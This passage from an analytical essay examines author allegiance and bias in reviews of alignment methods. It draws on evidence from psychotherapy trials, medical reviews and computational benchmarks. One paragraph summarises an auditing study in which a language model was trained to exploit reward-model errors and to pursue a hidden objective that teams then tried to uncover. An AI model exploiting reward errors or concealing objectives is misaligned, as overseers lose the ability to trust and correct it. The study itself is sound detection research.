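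Each example is a real difficulty, but the essay lists only disappointments, and some fall outside narrower definitions of mechanistic interpretability. Räuker and colleagues' survey of internal methods excludes saliency maps and other methods that attribute a decision to parts of the input. The newsletter copy of the essay says that Google DeepMind had given mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, whereas the copy on the AI Frontiers website correctly limits this to SAEs.

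Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the individual parts. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced it. They hint at this in the essay when they write that "we have used" the approach to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, among other things. They mention no failures and give no baseline for comparison.

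AxBench had been public for four months when Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended that funders move money from SAEs to representation engineering, but their essay doesn't mention its results. LAT, a technique from the original representation engineering paper, steered slightly worse than SAEs and detected concepts only slightly better. This doesn't refute representation engineering, which includes many other techniques, and DeepMind's winning probes have more in common with it than with SAEs. But funders needed to know that LAT had lost to SAEs on steering in a direct comparison.

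The essay also leaves out the most favourable evidence of that spring. In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about errors in RLHF reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that its training had not rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

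The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, so the result can't show how much interpretability contributed to their success. The researchers had also planted the objective, and a model that acquired one by accident might be harder to interpret. Still, the exercise is close to the test that Räuker and colleagues asked for in 2022, and the tools helped. Hendrycks and Hiscott had reason to know of it, because they were responding to an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that describes it. The other critics can't be faulted for leaving it out, since they all wrote before March 2025.

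### Three claims and how they fared

Räuker and colleagues claimed in 2022 that interpretability research had produced few methods that were competitive in real applications and had no widely accepted benchmarks. The claim about benchmarks is out of date, since researchers now have AxBench and SAEBench, although both cover only some of the uses of interpretability. The claim about methods has held up better, and Sharkey and colleagues' concession about baselines that ignore a model's internals supports it. Casper co-wrote both papers, so the concession is not fully independent of the original claim.

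Other interpretability researchers have since taken up the complaint. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra and Wiegreffe, describe "mounting concern" that much of the work has had no practical impact, and want researchers to judge it by the decisions it makes possible. Lee and six co-authors argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that the methods must produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which is nearly what Räuker and colleagues demanded four years earlier. The best counterexample to the complaint is Google DeepMind's near-perfect probes, since Räuker and colleagues count probing as interpretability.

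Segerie's August 2023 claim about auditing has held up less well. He later reviewed his own post and publicly marked its errors, which few reviewers do, whether friendly or hostile. He wrote that some of its claims "are now incorrect" and that he had become more optimistic, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering, but he still stands by what the post says about priorities. The auditing study is a more direct reason to revise the claim, because people used interpretability to help find a model's hidden objective. The study doesn't refute him, for the reasons already given, and the negative results on SAEs have weakened one of his reasons for optimism.

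The AxBench claim that SAEs can't compete at steering drew the most replies. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that Wu and colleagues had chosen the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the model's output. Arad and colleagues therefore amplified each feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured whether words linked to the feature became more likely. Keeping only the features with the largest effects, they reached steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of the larger Gemma model, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported.

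The improvement due to the filter is smaller than it looks. When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test without the filter, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they had drawn different instructions. The filter also discards concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for rival methods cover all the concepts. Arad and colleagues claim that their method reaches 90.7% of the best score for a method that works on activations at the earlier layer. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but the best such method was ReFT-r1 with 0.630. Measured against ReFT-r1, the figure is 87%, so the error favours the method they defend.

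Other teams also got better steering from SAEs by choosing features more carefully. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, raised average scores on three models with a different selection rule, though the relative gain was smallest on the largest model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, then kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, SAEs then came close to LoRA's score in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, having also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal, and they describe steering with features as controlled "damage" to a model that is more useful in research than in products.

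The filter that Arad and colleagues proposed may not work everywhere. *From Input to Output* (September 2026) compares it with a new filter on 500 AxBench concepts in the smaller Gemma model, averaging performance over different shares of concepts kept. The new filter did 30.5% better than the old one and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the old one did about 6% worse than no filter. This comparison also comes from people with a competing method. As of late 2026, the broad claim in AxBench's abstract needs qualifying, because well-chosen SAE features can steer about as well as some fine-tuning methods for the concepts they cover. None of these replies that tested the finding that prompting steers better overturned it.

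## Studies of review authors in medicine and psychotherapy

Medicine has far more reviews than alignment does, and medical researchers have studied dozens or hundreds at a time to see whether the authors' expertise, beliefs or funding predict their conclusions. Psychotherapy is the closest match to alignment research. The people who test a therapy have often invented it or trained others in it, and therapists always know which treatment they are giving, so belief in a therapy can affect a trial at many points.

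### Content experts and methodologists

Medical journals used to choose review authors for their standing. In the 1980s Andy Oxman asked journal editors how they judged reviews, as he tells Gordon Guyatt in *Medicine's methodological debt to the social sciences* (Oxman and Guyatt, 2014). Most relied on experts rather than methods. One said his committee controlled the quality of manuscripts in advance by picking qualified authors. Only one editor required authors to use scientific methods and describe them, and he published very few reviews as a result. Oxman had earlier worked as a general practitioner in a remote community, with no time to read the original studies. On disputed questions, such as how to manage high blood pressure, he went by the prestige of the author, institution or journal, but people of equal prestige often disagreed. *The science of reviewing research* (Oxman and Guyatt,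 1993) drew attention to the shortcomings of relying on experts to combine research.

Specialists in the treatment under review, or content experts, usually start with strong opinions about it. Gøtzsche and Ioannidis (2012), in *Content area experts as authors*, argued that this makes an unbiased review difficult, and that clinicians find it particularly hard to acknowledge harms that their own treatments may cause. Uttley and Montgomery (2017), in *The influence of the team in conducting a systematic review*, cite this argument but also criticize methodologists. They write that statisticians and modellers are likely to recommend methods that they have used before and are good at, and that a team preoccupied with differences between trials may say little about whether the results apply outside them. Methodologists can therefore have an allegiance too, to a kind of analysis rather than a treatment.

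The usual defence of content experts is that outsiders leave things out. Prince, Del Mar and Glasziou debated this in *EBM in action* (2002), an exchange of letters in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. Del Mar and Glasziou agreed with Prince that a review needs expertise, but asked which kind. They wrote that content experts may ignore studies that don't fit their view or give too much weight to studies they know well, while experts in systematic reviews are likely to make other errors, especially omissions, because they know the subject less well. Del Mar and Glasziou did not count either kind of error, but both kinds appear in the SAE reviews by Shu and colleagues, who use the technique, and Lamsiyah and colleagues, who don't.

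To measure how far experts and methodologists differ, researchers asked 67 members of guideline panels, which turn evidence into recommendations for doctors, to rate the certainty of the evidence from 1 to 4 before and after meeting. Fourteen were chairs or methodologists and 53 were content experts. Where the ratings before the meeting were high, the content experts on average rated the evidence 1.3 points higher afterwards than the methodologists did.

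The statistics for this result are inconsistent. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.34 to 3.7, but two ratings on this scale can differ by at most 3. The reported p-value is below 0.0001, but an interval of that width around 1.3 implies a value of roughly 0.1. If the figures are ratios, the interval includes 1, the value that would mean no difference. Specialists plausibly have more confidence in their field's evidence than methodologists do, but this study can't show how much more.

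### Measuring allegiance in therapy trials

The best measurements of allegiance concern the people who run trials, and only indirectly those who review them. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite Luborsky and colleagues (1999), who called allegiance a "wild card" and found that researchers' allegiances explained 69% of the variance in outcomes in studies comparing psychotherapies.

Later estimates are much lower. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, about 7%, which is a tenth of the older figure. The correlation held across different treatments, groups of patients and ways of measuring allegiance.

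The blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) explains that researchers who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find evidence of it in their meta-analyses. The average of 0.262 therefore combines estimates by believers and doubters, and may be too high or too low depending on which group was right.

*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covers 240 randomized trials from 30 meta-analyses that compared a psychotherapy with a control such as a waiting list, usual care or a placebo. The meta-analyses came from Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments and has its own rules on conflicts of interest. A trial counted as allegiant if there was evidence that a co-author favoured the therapy, for example because they had developed it or had trained or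 supervised the therapists. Two raters judged this without seeing the results, and agreed on 216 of the 240 trials.

The team then calculated, for each meta-analysis,

$$\mathrm{ROR}=\frac{\mathrm{OR}_{\text{allegiant}}}{\mathrm{OR}_{\text{non-allegiant}}}.$$

OR is the odds ratio, the number by which a therapy multiplies the odds of a good outcome. If ROR is above 1, the therapy looks better in trials by people committed to it. The average ROR was 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.66. The paper's main text gives a p-value of 0.030. The abstract misprints it as 0.30, which would mean that chance could easily explain the result.

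Suppose that 30% of people on a waiting list recover, and that researchers with no allegiance to a therapy find that it doubles the odds of recovery. Recovery then rises to 46%. In a trial of the same therapy by researchers with an allegiance to it, the average inflation of 1.31 would raise the figure to 53%. That is enough to change which of two similar treatments looks better, but not enough to make a useless treatment look very effective.

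The effect varied widely around the average. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, therapies did better in the non-allegiant trials. Dragioti and colleagues found almost no allegiance effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, with an ROR of 1.07, and they suggest that its researchers have learned to run better trials. The ROR was 2.39 where a researcher had both invented the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, but this estimate comes from only six comparisons and its interval runs from 1.15 to 4.99. For weaker ties, such as training or supervising therapists without having invented the therapy, the ROR was 0.64, and the interval included 1. If the same pattern holds in alignment, method developers would be a greater concern than regular users, but these subgroups are too small to rely on.

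Dragioti and colleagues also had to exclude nine Cochrane reviews because every trial in them was allegiant, which left no non-allegiant trials for comparison. Their method therefore can't measure allegiance where it is most common. Readers of the original research would also have had trouble spotting it. In an earlier study of 146 meta-analyses of psychotherapy, the same group found that only 25 reported allegiance and six properly controlled for it.

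### Researchers may favour what works

Allegiance and outcome may be correlated for reasons other than bias. A researcher who has watched a therapy work will probably come to favour it, and her later trials may just confirm that it works. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* distinguishes allegiance as a potential confounder, which is all that a correlation alone establishes, from allegiance as a proved cause.

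Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this explanation on treatments they assumed were equally effective. They collected 29 direct comparisons, from 20 studies, between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. If researchers only favour what works, their preferences should not predict the outcomes of such comparisons. Allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in outcomes.

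This is good evidence against the idea that allegiance merely follows the facts, but the results differed little, so the 12% is a share of a small amount. The test also doesn't rule out a third explanation, that each team delivers its favourite therapy more skilfully even though the two therapies are equally good on average. The dispute over DPO and PPO in alignment is a close parallel, because PPO did well only after careful tuning.

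Dragioti and colleagues have some evidence on skill, because some of the trials checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended. The ROR was 0.99 in trials that made this check and 1.54 in those that did not. The allegiance effect may work partly through how well or how faithfully therapists carry out each treatment. However, the intervals for the two RORs overlap widely, and the check was the only one of six factors to reach significance in a follow-up analysis (p = 0.042). With six factors tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

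*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011) analyzed 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers' allegiance to a therapy predicted outcomes more strongly in studies with weaker methods. Part of the effect came through differences in the treatments' conceptual quality, as researchers tended to compare a well-designed version of their own therapy with a poorer version of the other.

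Trials have often compared other therapies with a weak version of humanistic therapy, which relies heavily on the relationship between therapist and client. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, a meta-analysis of such comparisons, reports that a high proportion of the researchers had an allegiance against humanistic therapy. Many of the trials also used a humanistic treatment that was not bona fide, meaning not a full therapy of the kind a practitioner would offer. This can make the other therapies look better, as a weak baseline can for a new method in machine learning. An earlier study of supportive therapy for depression, a relative of humanistic therapy, found it as effective as other treatments once the analysis controlled for allegiance. The meta-analysis attributes these problems to researchers' ordinary belief in their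 own ideas and does not suggest that anyone set out to skew the results.

A clinic choosing a therapy should expect the smaller effect whether skill or bias explains the inflated results, because its own therapists will not have the inventor's training or enthusiasm.

### Spin in reviews

Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are. For example, a trial's authors might play down a disappointing main outcome and emphasize a better secondary one, or a reviewer might recommend a treatment that the evidence doesn't support. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) brought together 35 studies of spin. Only two measurements were available for systematic reviews and meta-analyses, and they found spin in 24.2% and 28.4% of them. The median for the main text of clinical trials was 56.5%.

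The exact percentages deserve little weight. *Spin and reporting bias in the use of platelet-rich plasma* found spin in all 79 reviews it examined of an injection for arthritic knees, while *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* found it in nearly 8%. The neuropathy study looked only at abstracts. The platelet-rich plasma study used a long list of faults that included hiding or not presenting conflicts of interest, so its total can't fairly test whether such conflicts lead to spin.

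Lieb, von der Osten-Sacken and colleagues (2016), in *Conflicts of interest and spin in reviews of psychological therapies*, come closest to addressing the question of who writes reviews. They searched two databases for systematic reviews from 2010 to 2013 on therapies for anxiety, depressive or personality disorders, and examined 95 of them. According to Uttley and Montgomery's summary, reviewers frequently had non-financial conflicts of interest, and in particular often included their own primary studies. In 15 of the reviews, authors had an undisclosed allegiance to a psychological therapy.

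Reviewers who include their own studies have to judge the quality of their own work, which is a problem, but leaving those studies out would also distort the review. Lieb and colleagues make their advice to journals conditional on further studies confirming that non-financial conflicts affect spin, in a passage quoted in Mad in America's *Conflicts of Interest Found in Psychotherapy Research*.

A small study can easily miss such a link. *Most Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses Reporting Clinical Outcomes of the Remplissage Procedure* examined 15 reviews of a shoulder operation and found spin in 13. It found no significant difference in spin between reviews that reported potential conflicts and reviews that did not, but it required a p-value below 0.005. With only two reviews free of spin, the usual exact test can't give a p-value below about 0.01 however the conflicts are distributed, so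 the null result is uninformative.

Measures of spin also miss much of what matters in the alignment reviews, because they mostly compare a paper's conclusions with its own results. A reviewer who never cites an unfavourable study can write conclusions that match everything in the review, and the review will be rated as having little spin.

### Money

*Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 by their conclusions, quality and authors' affiliations. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful.

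The 88 is probably an odds ratio. If it were a ratio of shares, at most about 1% of the unaffiliated reviews could have called passive smoking harmless, since the share of affiliated reviews can't exceed 100%. If, say, 10% of unaffiliated reviews had called it harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would put the affiliated share at about 91%, or nine times as high. This is still a huge difference, and the choice of topic can't easily explain it because all the reviews addressed the same question. Few of them were systematic, so their authors had plenty of freedom in choosing and weighing studies. Three quarters didn't disclose their funding, so most readers could not have seen the connection.

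Uttley and Montgomery describe a study by Ebrahim and colleagues of 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants. In 29% of them, at least one author worked for the drug's manufacturer, and 79% had some link to industry. Meta-analyses with a manufacturer's employee as an author were 22 times less likely to contain negative statements about the drug. Part of this gap could arise because companies choose to review drugs and outcomes for which they expect good results, but that would also mislead readers. Uttley and Montgomery also report that, among 220 reviews of psoriasis treatments, those with many authors with conflicts of interest were of lower quality.

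Chiu and colleagues tested whether industry sponsorship predicts spin and got inconclusive results, possibly because the studies they combined differed so much. There are financial interests in psychotherapy too, although personal belief gets more attention there. The University of Cambridge's *Two-thirds of studies on 'psychosocial' treatments fail to declare conflicts of interest* (2015) reports that the creators of commercially sold counselling programmes increasingly profit from public health services, and that most of the research on some leading programmes did not disclose serious conflicts of interest.

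### Groups of authors

In a large group, one member's bias can offset another's, but only if the organizers invite people who disagree. Panel stacking means filling a panel with people who already hold the same view, so that their agreement mostly reflects who chose them. This can happen even if no member has money at stake, and a few organizers can stack a panel if they pick the other members. Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues, in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, warn that the practice undermines consensus statements, in which a group of experts publishes its shared conclusions.

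Their paper has more than 60 authors from universities and hospitals in many countries. Two of them, Guyatt and John Ioannidis, had criticized reliance on experts years before. Readers could reasonably ask how the organizers chose these authors, too. The number of authors is weak evidence that the argument is right.

Author lists can also change during a review. Uttley and Montgomery cite a study of 195 reviews whose teams had registered their plans in a public database. The published reviews had more authors than the plans had team members. A reader who sees only the final list can't tell who set the question and who joined after the main decisions.

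The same applies to large alignment papers. To judge whether the joint paper on monitoring chains of thought represents the field, for example, a reader would need to know whom the organizers invited and who declined.

### What carries over to alignment

The therapy studies make the allegiance hypothesis more credible for alignment, because they found an effect among people who mostly had no obvious intention to mislead. If the effect in alignment is similar in size, allegiance would bias close comparisons, such as PPO against DPO on general benchmarks, but rarely reverse large differences. Conflict-of-interest forms would be a poor guide to allegiance, since they tend to cover recent payments and not years spent developing a method.

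But most of this evidence concerns experimenters, who can influence the treatment itself. Reviewers can only select and describe finished studies. The tobacco and antidepressant figures do concern reviewers, but ones with ties to companies that had a direct interest in the conclusion. The closest match in alignment would be a company's review of how safe its own models are.

Medicine can also pool its results in a way that alignment usually can't. Trials of a treatment for depression measure much the same outcome in much the same kind of patient. Even when they use different questionnaires, reviewers can divide the difference between the groups by its standard deviation and put every trial on one scale. Dragioti and colleagues went further and combined these standardized differences, $d$, with yes-or-no outcomes such as recovery, on the assumption that an underlying score follows a logistic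 distribution. Under that assumption,

$$\ln \mathrm{OR}=\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}}\,d.$$

A similar conversion would not make sense for most SAE studies. One team reports how well a classifier detects harmful prompts, another how strongly a feature steers a model's answers, and a third what share of planted features an SAE recovers. The studies also use different models, layers and training data, so an average would have no clear meaning. Shared benchmarks such as AxBench give teams the same outcome measure, but too few independent teams have used them to allow a comparison between developers' scores and everyone else's. Even with 240 trials, Dragioti and colleagues had a wide interval, from 1.03 to 1.66.

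Without pooling, a reviewer has to weigh studies by judgement, which allegiance can more easily influence. Medicine's rules still leave room for this. Uttley and Montgomery cite a comparison of 47 Cochrane reviews with their published protocols, which found major changes in 43. Some changes are justified because reviewers learn about the evidence as they read it, but an author who already knows the results can also choose a change that suits her. In a sample of 682 systematic reviews, at least a third did not report using a protocol.

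Disagreements between reviewers about a result are easier to settle by experiment in alignment than in psychotherapy, provided that the original team has released its code, data and settings. Researchers can rerun many alignment experiments on the same public model and data, but they cannot treat the same patients again under a different therapist.

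## Studies of developers' own evaluations in computational research

A reviewer who summarizes papers accurately still passes on any slant in them. Developers of new methods ran many of the comparisons that alignment reviewers rely on, including the first tests of DPO. In bioinformatics, statistics and software engineering, researchers have measured how much better methods look when their developers test them.

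### The self-assessment trap

Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) named the problem in *The self-assessment trap*. In computational biology, referees and journals require people who propose a method to compare it with existing ones, which makes them "judge, jury and executioner" of their own work. In all 57 papers of this kind that they examined, the developers' own method came first on at least one measure or data set. A mediocre method will often do this by luck when there are several tests. When papers used more than two performance measures, most methods did not come first on all of them, so developers did publish some unfavorable results.

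In the same month, *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the statistics blog Simply Statistics, described a series of talks about software that matches short fragments of DNA to a reference genome. According to the post, every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. This is a useful way to read biased comparisons, since the speakers had less reason to favour a rival's program than their own, but it requires that they ran all the rival programs competently.

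*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) surveyed seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning, and found 55 articles from 2010 to 2012 that compared classification methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method and 12 only compared existing ones. None of the 43 reported that the new method was worse than its competitors. Five of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner.

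The 43 divided about evenly among claims of general superiority, claims of similar accuracy with another advantage such as speed, and claims of similar performance with no particular advantage, so many were fairly modest. The survey describes this sorting as subjective.

The absence of negative results could come from biased testing or from developers dropping failed methods without publishing the results. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a good result by luck, and one adjusts the method until it outperforms its competitors. Even a careful reviewer would then find only two papers, both favourable, and no sign of the other eight attempts.

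### The same pair of methods in later papers

New methods might also win because they are better. To separate progress from bias, *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) tracks the same pairs of methods across papers. Suppose the developers of method B report that it beats an older method, A. Later, the developers of method C compare C with both. They want C to win but have no obvious stake in whether A or B comes second, so their paper counts as neutral for comparing A and B.

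The team applied this to 27 studies of software that cleans the raw data from a chip measuring chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. In the papers that introduced them, the newer methods ranked above the older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In neutral papers, the same methods ranked higher in 64.3% of 77 comparisons, with ties counted as half. The newer methods do seem to have been better on average, but their developers' papers made the advantage look far more reliable than it was.

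Many of the papers contained several tests. When the team counted each test instead of each paper's overall ranking, the newer method won 83.2% of the time in its developers' papers and 61.2% in neutral ones. The gap fell from 30 percentage points to 22, mostly because the newer method had lost some individual tests in developers' papers where it won overall.

Buchka and colleagues present the study as an illustration. They didn't search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers came from developers and expected those papers to be optimistic. They counted a narrow win the same as a large one. They gave no confidence intervals, because results from the same paper or about the same method are not independent. The figures also can't show why the newer methods did worse later on. Their developers may have made them look better than they were, or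 later researchers may have used them badly.

### Swapping the tests

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, used an experiment to look for the reasons for this optimism. For each of two tasks, they took two methods, reproduced each developer team's results, and then ran each method through the other team's tests. Three of the four methods did worse on the other team's tests.

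The first task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes using several kinds of molecular data. A method did well if the groups it found differed in how long patients survived. A method called PINSPlus found significant differences in 25 of 34 data sets when its developers tested it, far more than its competitors did. PINSPlus was among the three worst methods on nearly the same criterion in the tests another team had used for its own method, NEMO.

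Both teams took their data from the same public archive, and all ten of NEMO's cancer types were among PINSPlus's 34. PINSPlus succeeded on nine of those ten in its own developers' version of the data. The main difference was apparently how the teams prepared the data. For each cancer type, NEMO's developers kept only the 5,000 most variable DNA methylation measurements, while PINSPlus's developers kept between about 22,000 and 375,000. A reviewer who saw that both papers used the same archive could easily assume that their results were comparable.

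Of the four, only NEMO still beat the competing methods in PINSPlus's tests, though it found significant differences in only 16 of the 34 data sets. Its developers had evaluated it by adding it to a benchmark they had already published and intended to be neutral, which left them less freedom to choose tests that suited NEMO. One case can't show that the fixed design made the difference, but the result is what one would expect if flexible designs cause much of the problem.

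The second task was to find genes whose activity differs between two conditions, using simulated data. A method called SFMEB came first in 13 of the 15 settings its developers used, but last in 17 of the 24 settings used by the developers of another method, MBCdeg. MBCdeg came last in 10 of the 15 settings used by SFMEB's developers. In both tasks, changing the data affected the rankings more than changing the competing methods did.

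Not every error favoured the developers. Nießl and colleagues found that SFMEB's developers had miscalculated some scores because of a default setting in a software package. The mistake made some competitors look better than they were, and SFMEB's lead grew after the correction.

The experiment covers only four methods, which may not be typical, because the team could use only papers with working public code. Most of the papers they considered had none. The team also knew the methods less well than the developers did. For example, they kept PINSPlus's usual settings for NEMO's data, whereas PINSPlus's developers might have normalized the data first.

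Some methods may have been tested on problems they were not built for. NEMO can handle patients for whom a whole type of data is missing, but PINSPlus can't, so PINSPlus's tests did not measure this ability. A developer's favourable result can be correct for the method's intended use but mislead a reviewer who generalizes from it.

### How a comparison becomes slanted

Choosing the data is the easiest way to slant a comparison. The pure comparisons that Boulesteix and her colleagues surveyed used a median of five data sets. If two methods are equally good and chance decides which one does better on each data set, a developer who tries five has a 97% chance of finding at least one that favours the new method. Reporting only that one would be blatant, but a developer can usually find a defensible reason to drop one or two of the others.

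Developers give their own method more attention. They look for a bug when it scores badly, but are more likely to accept a bad score for a competing method. They may also leave the competing method at its default settings, which particularly hurts methods that need careful tuning, such as PPO.

When a paper names a competitor, the version it tested may be a weak baseline. SFMEB's and MBCdeg's developers both compared their methods with edgeR, a widely used program. MBCdeg's developers used one of edgeR's standard workflows, while SFMEB's developers used three different procedures under that name, only one of which would normally count as edgeR. They did this because some of their simulations had a single sample per group, which the standard program can't handle. But "outperforms edgeR" still means something different in the two papers, and reviewers rarely have time to read the code. The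 disputes over baselines for sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty.

Unreported attempts can give a developer's method an advantage even when every published number is accurate. For example, a developer might test four versions of a new method against one competitor. If all five are equally good and their scores differ only by independent chance, each is equally likely to score highest, so one of the developer's versions will do so 80% of the time. In practice, versions of one method tend to succeed and fail together, which makes the advantage smaller.

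Repeating a training run and keeping the best result works in the same way, because neural networks trained from different random starting points can score differently. In *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, Trosten criticizes the usual practice of reporting a few scores from a single run. He lists eight questionable practices in evaluating new methods and reports that they were widespread in recent papers from a leading conference.

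### How much depends on the research group

In software defect prediction, researchers train models to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Martin Shepperd, David Bowes and Tracy Hall combined 600 results from 42 studies of this task in a 2014 meta-analysis. The type of learning algorithm explained 1.3% of the variation in accuracy, while the research group explained 31%. They attributed the effect of research group to researcher bias.

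The 31% does not measure how much developers favour their own methods. A skilled group, or one with easy data, could get high scores for every algorithm it tests.

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, objected that the groups also differed in their data and in their metrics, the measurements of code they gave to the models. Of the 23 groups, 13 had used only one family of data sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between group and metrics was 0.65, and that between group and data was 0.56. When factors overlap this much, the usual analysis of variance credits the variation they jointly explain to whichever factor the analyst enters first. The group's apparent importance therefore depended partly on the order of the factors.

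To avoid this, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues looked only at results on data from Eclipse, a programming tool, and modelled research group and metrics separately. The metrics accounted for 23.5% of the variation and the research group for 12.7%. They concluded that the original result had more to do with groups reusing the same data and metrics.

Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, answered that the new analysis used only 21% of their data. They found that the group still mattered more than the algorithm in a larger subset. The two teams disagreed partly because one compared the group with the metrics and the other compared it with the algorithm. Even in the Eclipse analysis, the group accounted for slightly more than the algorithm, at 12.7% against 12.2%.

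Neither side can fully separate a group's influence from its data, because groups influence their results partly by choosing the data. Reviewers should still take the overlap seriously, because five papers in which one group reuses the same data and code provide much less independent evidence than five papers from different groups.

### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for a neutral comparison study. The study's main purpose must be the comparison itself, its authors must be reasonably neutral, and they must choose the methods, data and measures of success rationally. Boulesteix and colleagues consider someone who published a new method six months ago less neutral than someone who has used several of the methods as a statistical consultant.

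A comparison by outsiders with no stake in any method can still be unfair, because someone who knows one method much better than another will probably get better results from it. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, therefore ask that a team have, at least as a group, about equal experience with every method, which they admit is very hard to achieve. One of their positive examples is a comparison of splines and fractional polynomials, two ways to fit curves to data, that experts in both wrote together.

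Neutral authors still have to make choices that can change the result. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, point out that some freedom always remains in the choice of data sets and performance measures. Sauer describes in a thesis how the results of an existing benchmark changed with such decisions, including how to rank the methods and how to handle a method that fails to produce a score. An author who prefers one method could easily exploit this freedom, but even a neutral author could reach an unusual result by accident.

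*Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* found that neither citations nor the choice of journal is a good sign of accurate bioinformatics software. Its accuracy data came from benchmarks that met the three conditions for neutrality. The finding gives reviewers who have no neutral comparison a reason not to rely on a method's reputation instead.

### Counting papers

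An example with invented figures shows how these biases affect a review. Methods A and B are equally good. A's developers have published ten papers that compare them, each with a probability of 0.8 of favouring A. Neutral researchers have published two, each with a probability of 0.5. On average, $10\times0.8+2\times0.5=9$ of the 12 papers will favour A, so a reviewer who counts them all equally may well conclude that A is better.

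The reviewer could give the neutral papers more weight. If each one counts as much as $w$ papers by the developers, the expected share in favour of A is

$$\frac{10\times0.8+2w\times0.5}{10+2w}=\frac{8+w}{10+2w}.$$

| Weight of each neutral paper | Expected share favouring A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 12 points |
| 4 | 67% | 17 points |
| 10 | 60% | 24 points |
| Neutral papers only | 50% | 35 points |

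Giving the neutral papers more weight brings the expected share closer to the correct 50%, but it also raises the standard deviation, so the result depends more on chance. If the reviewer counts only the two neutral papers, there is a 50% chance that both favour the same method, which would look like unanimous support for a difference that doesn't exist. In this example, a weight of about four gives the smallest average squared error, but weighting alone can't make up for having so few neutral studies.

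A reviewer who knew the developers' rate of 0.8 would expect eight favourable papers out of ten even if the methods were equally good, so that result is no reason to prefer A. But it doesn't rule out a real advantage either. If A is better, and this raises the probability of a favourable result to 0.9 for the developers' papers and 0.7 for the neutral ones, the expected number of favourable papers across both groups rises only from 9 to 10.4. That difference is about as large as the variation due to chance.

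Real reviewers don't know the rate. The bioinformatics figure of 83.2% for individual tests suggests that 0.8 is plausible, though the newer methods there also had a real advantage. The example also treats the papers as independent. If all ten came from one group with the same data and code, they might nearly all favour the same method. If B's developers had been equally active and equally biased, the two biases would roughly cancel, so the count depends partly on which method attracted more developers.

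The studies described here cover papers that propose or compare methods, so they don't measure what happens when a developer writes the survey. In the invented example, a developer who left out both neutral papers would raise the expected share for A from 75% to 80%. Most of the distortion would already be in the literature, but readers would lose the only two papers that could have helped them notice it.

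## Safeguards, and checks a reader can make

Few people know a technique well without having a stake in it, so journals and review teams rely on rules that limit what a biased author can do or help readers notice the bias. Alignment reviewers have adopted few of these rules. Readers can partly make up for this by checking a review against its references, which takes a few hours.

### Disclosure and recusal

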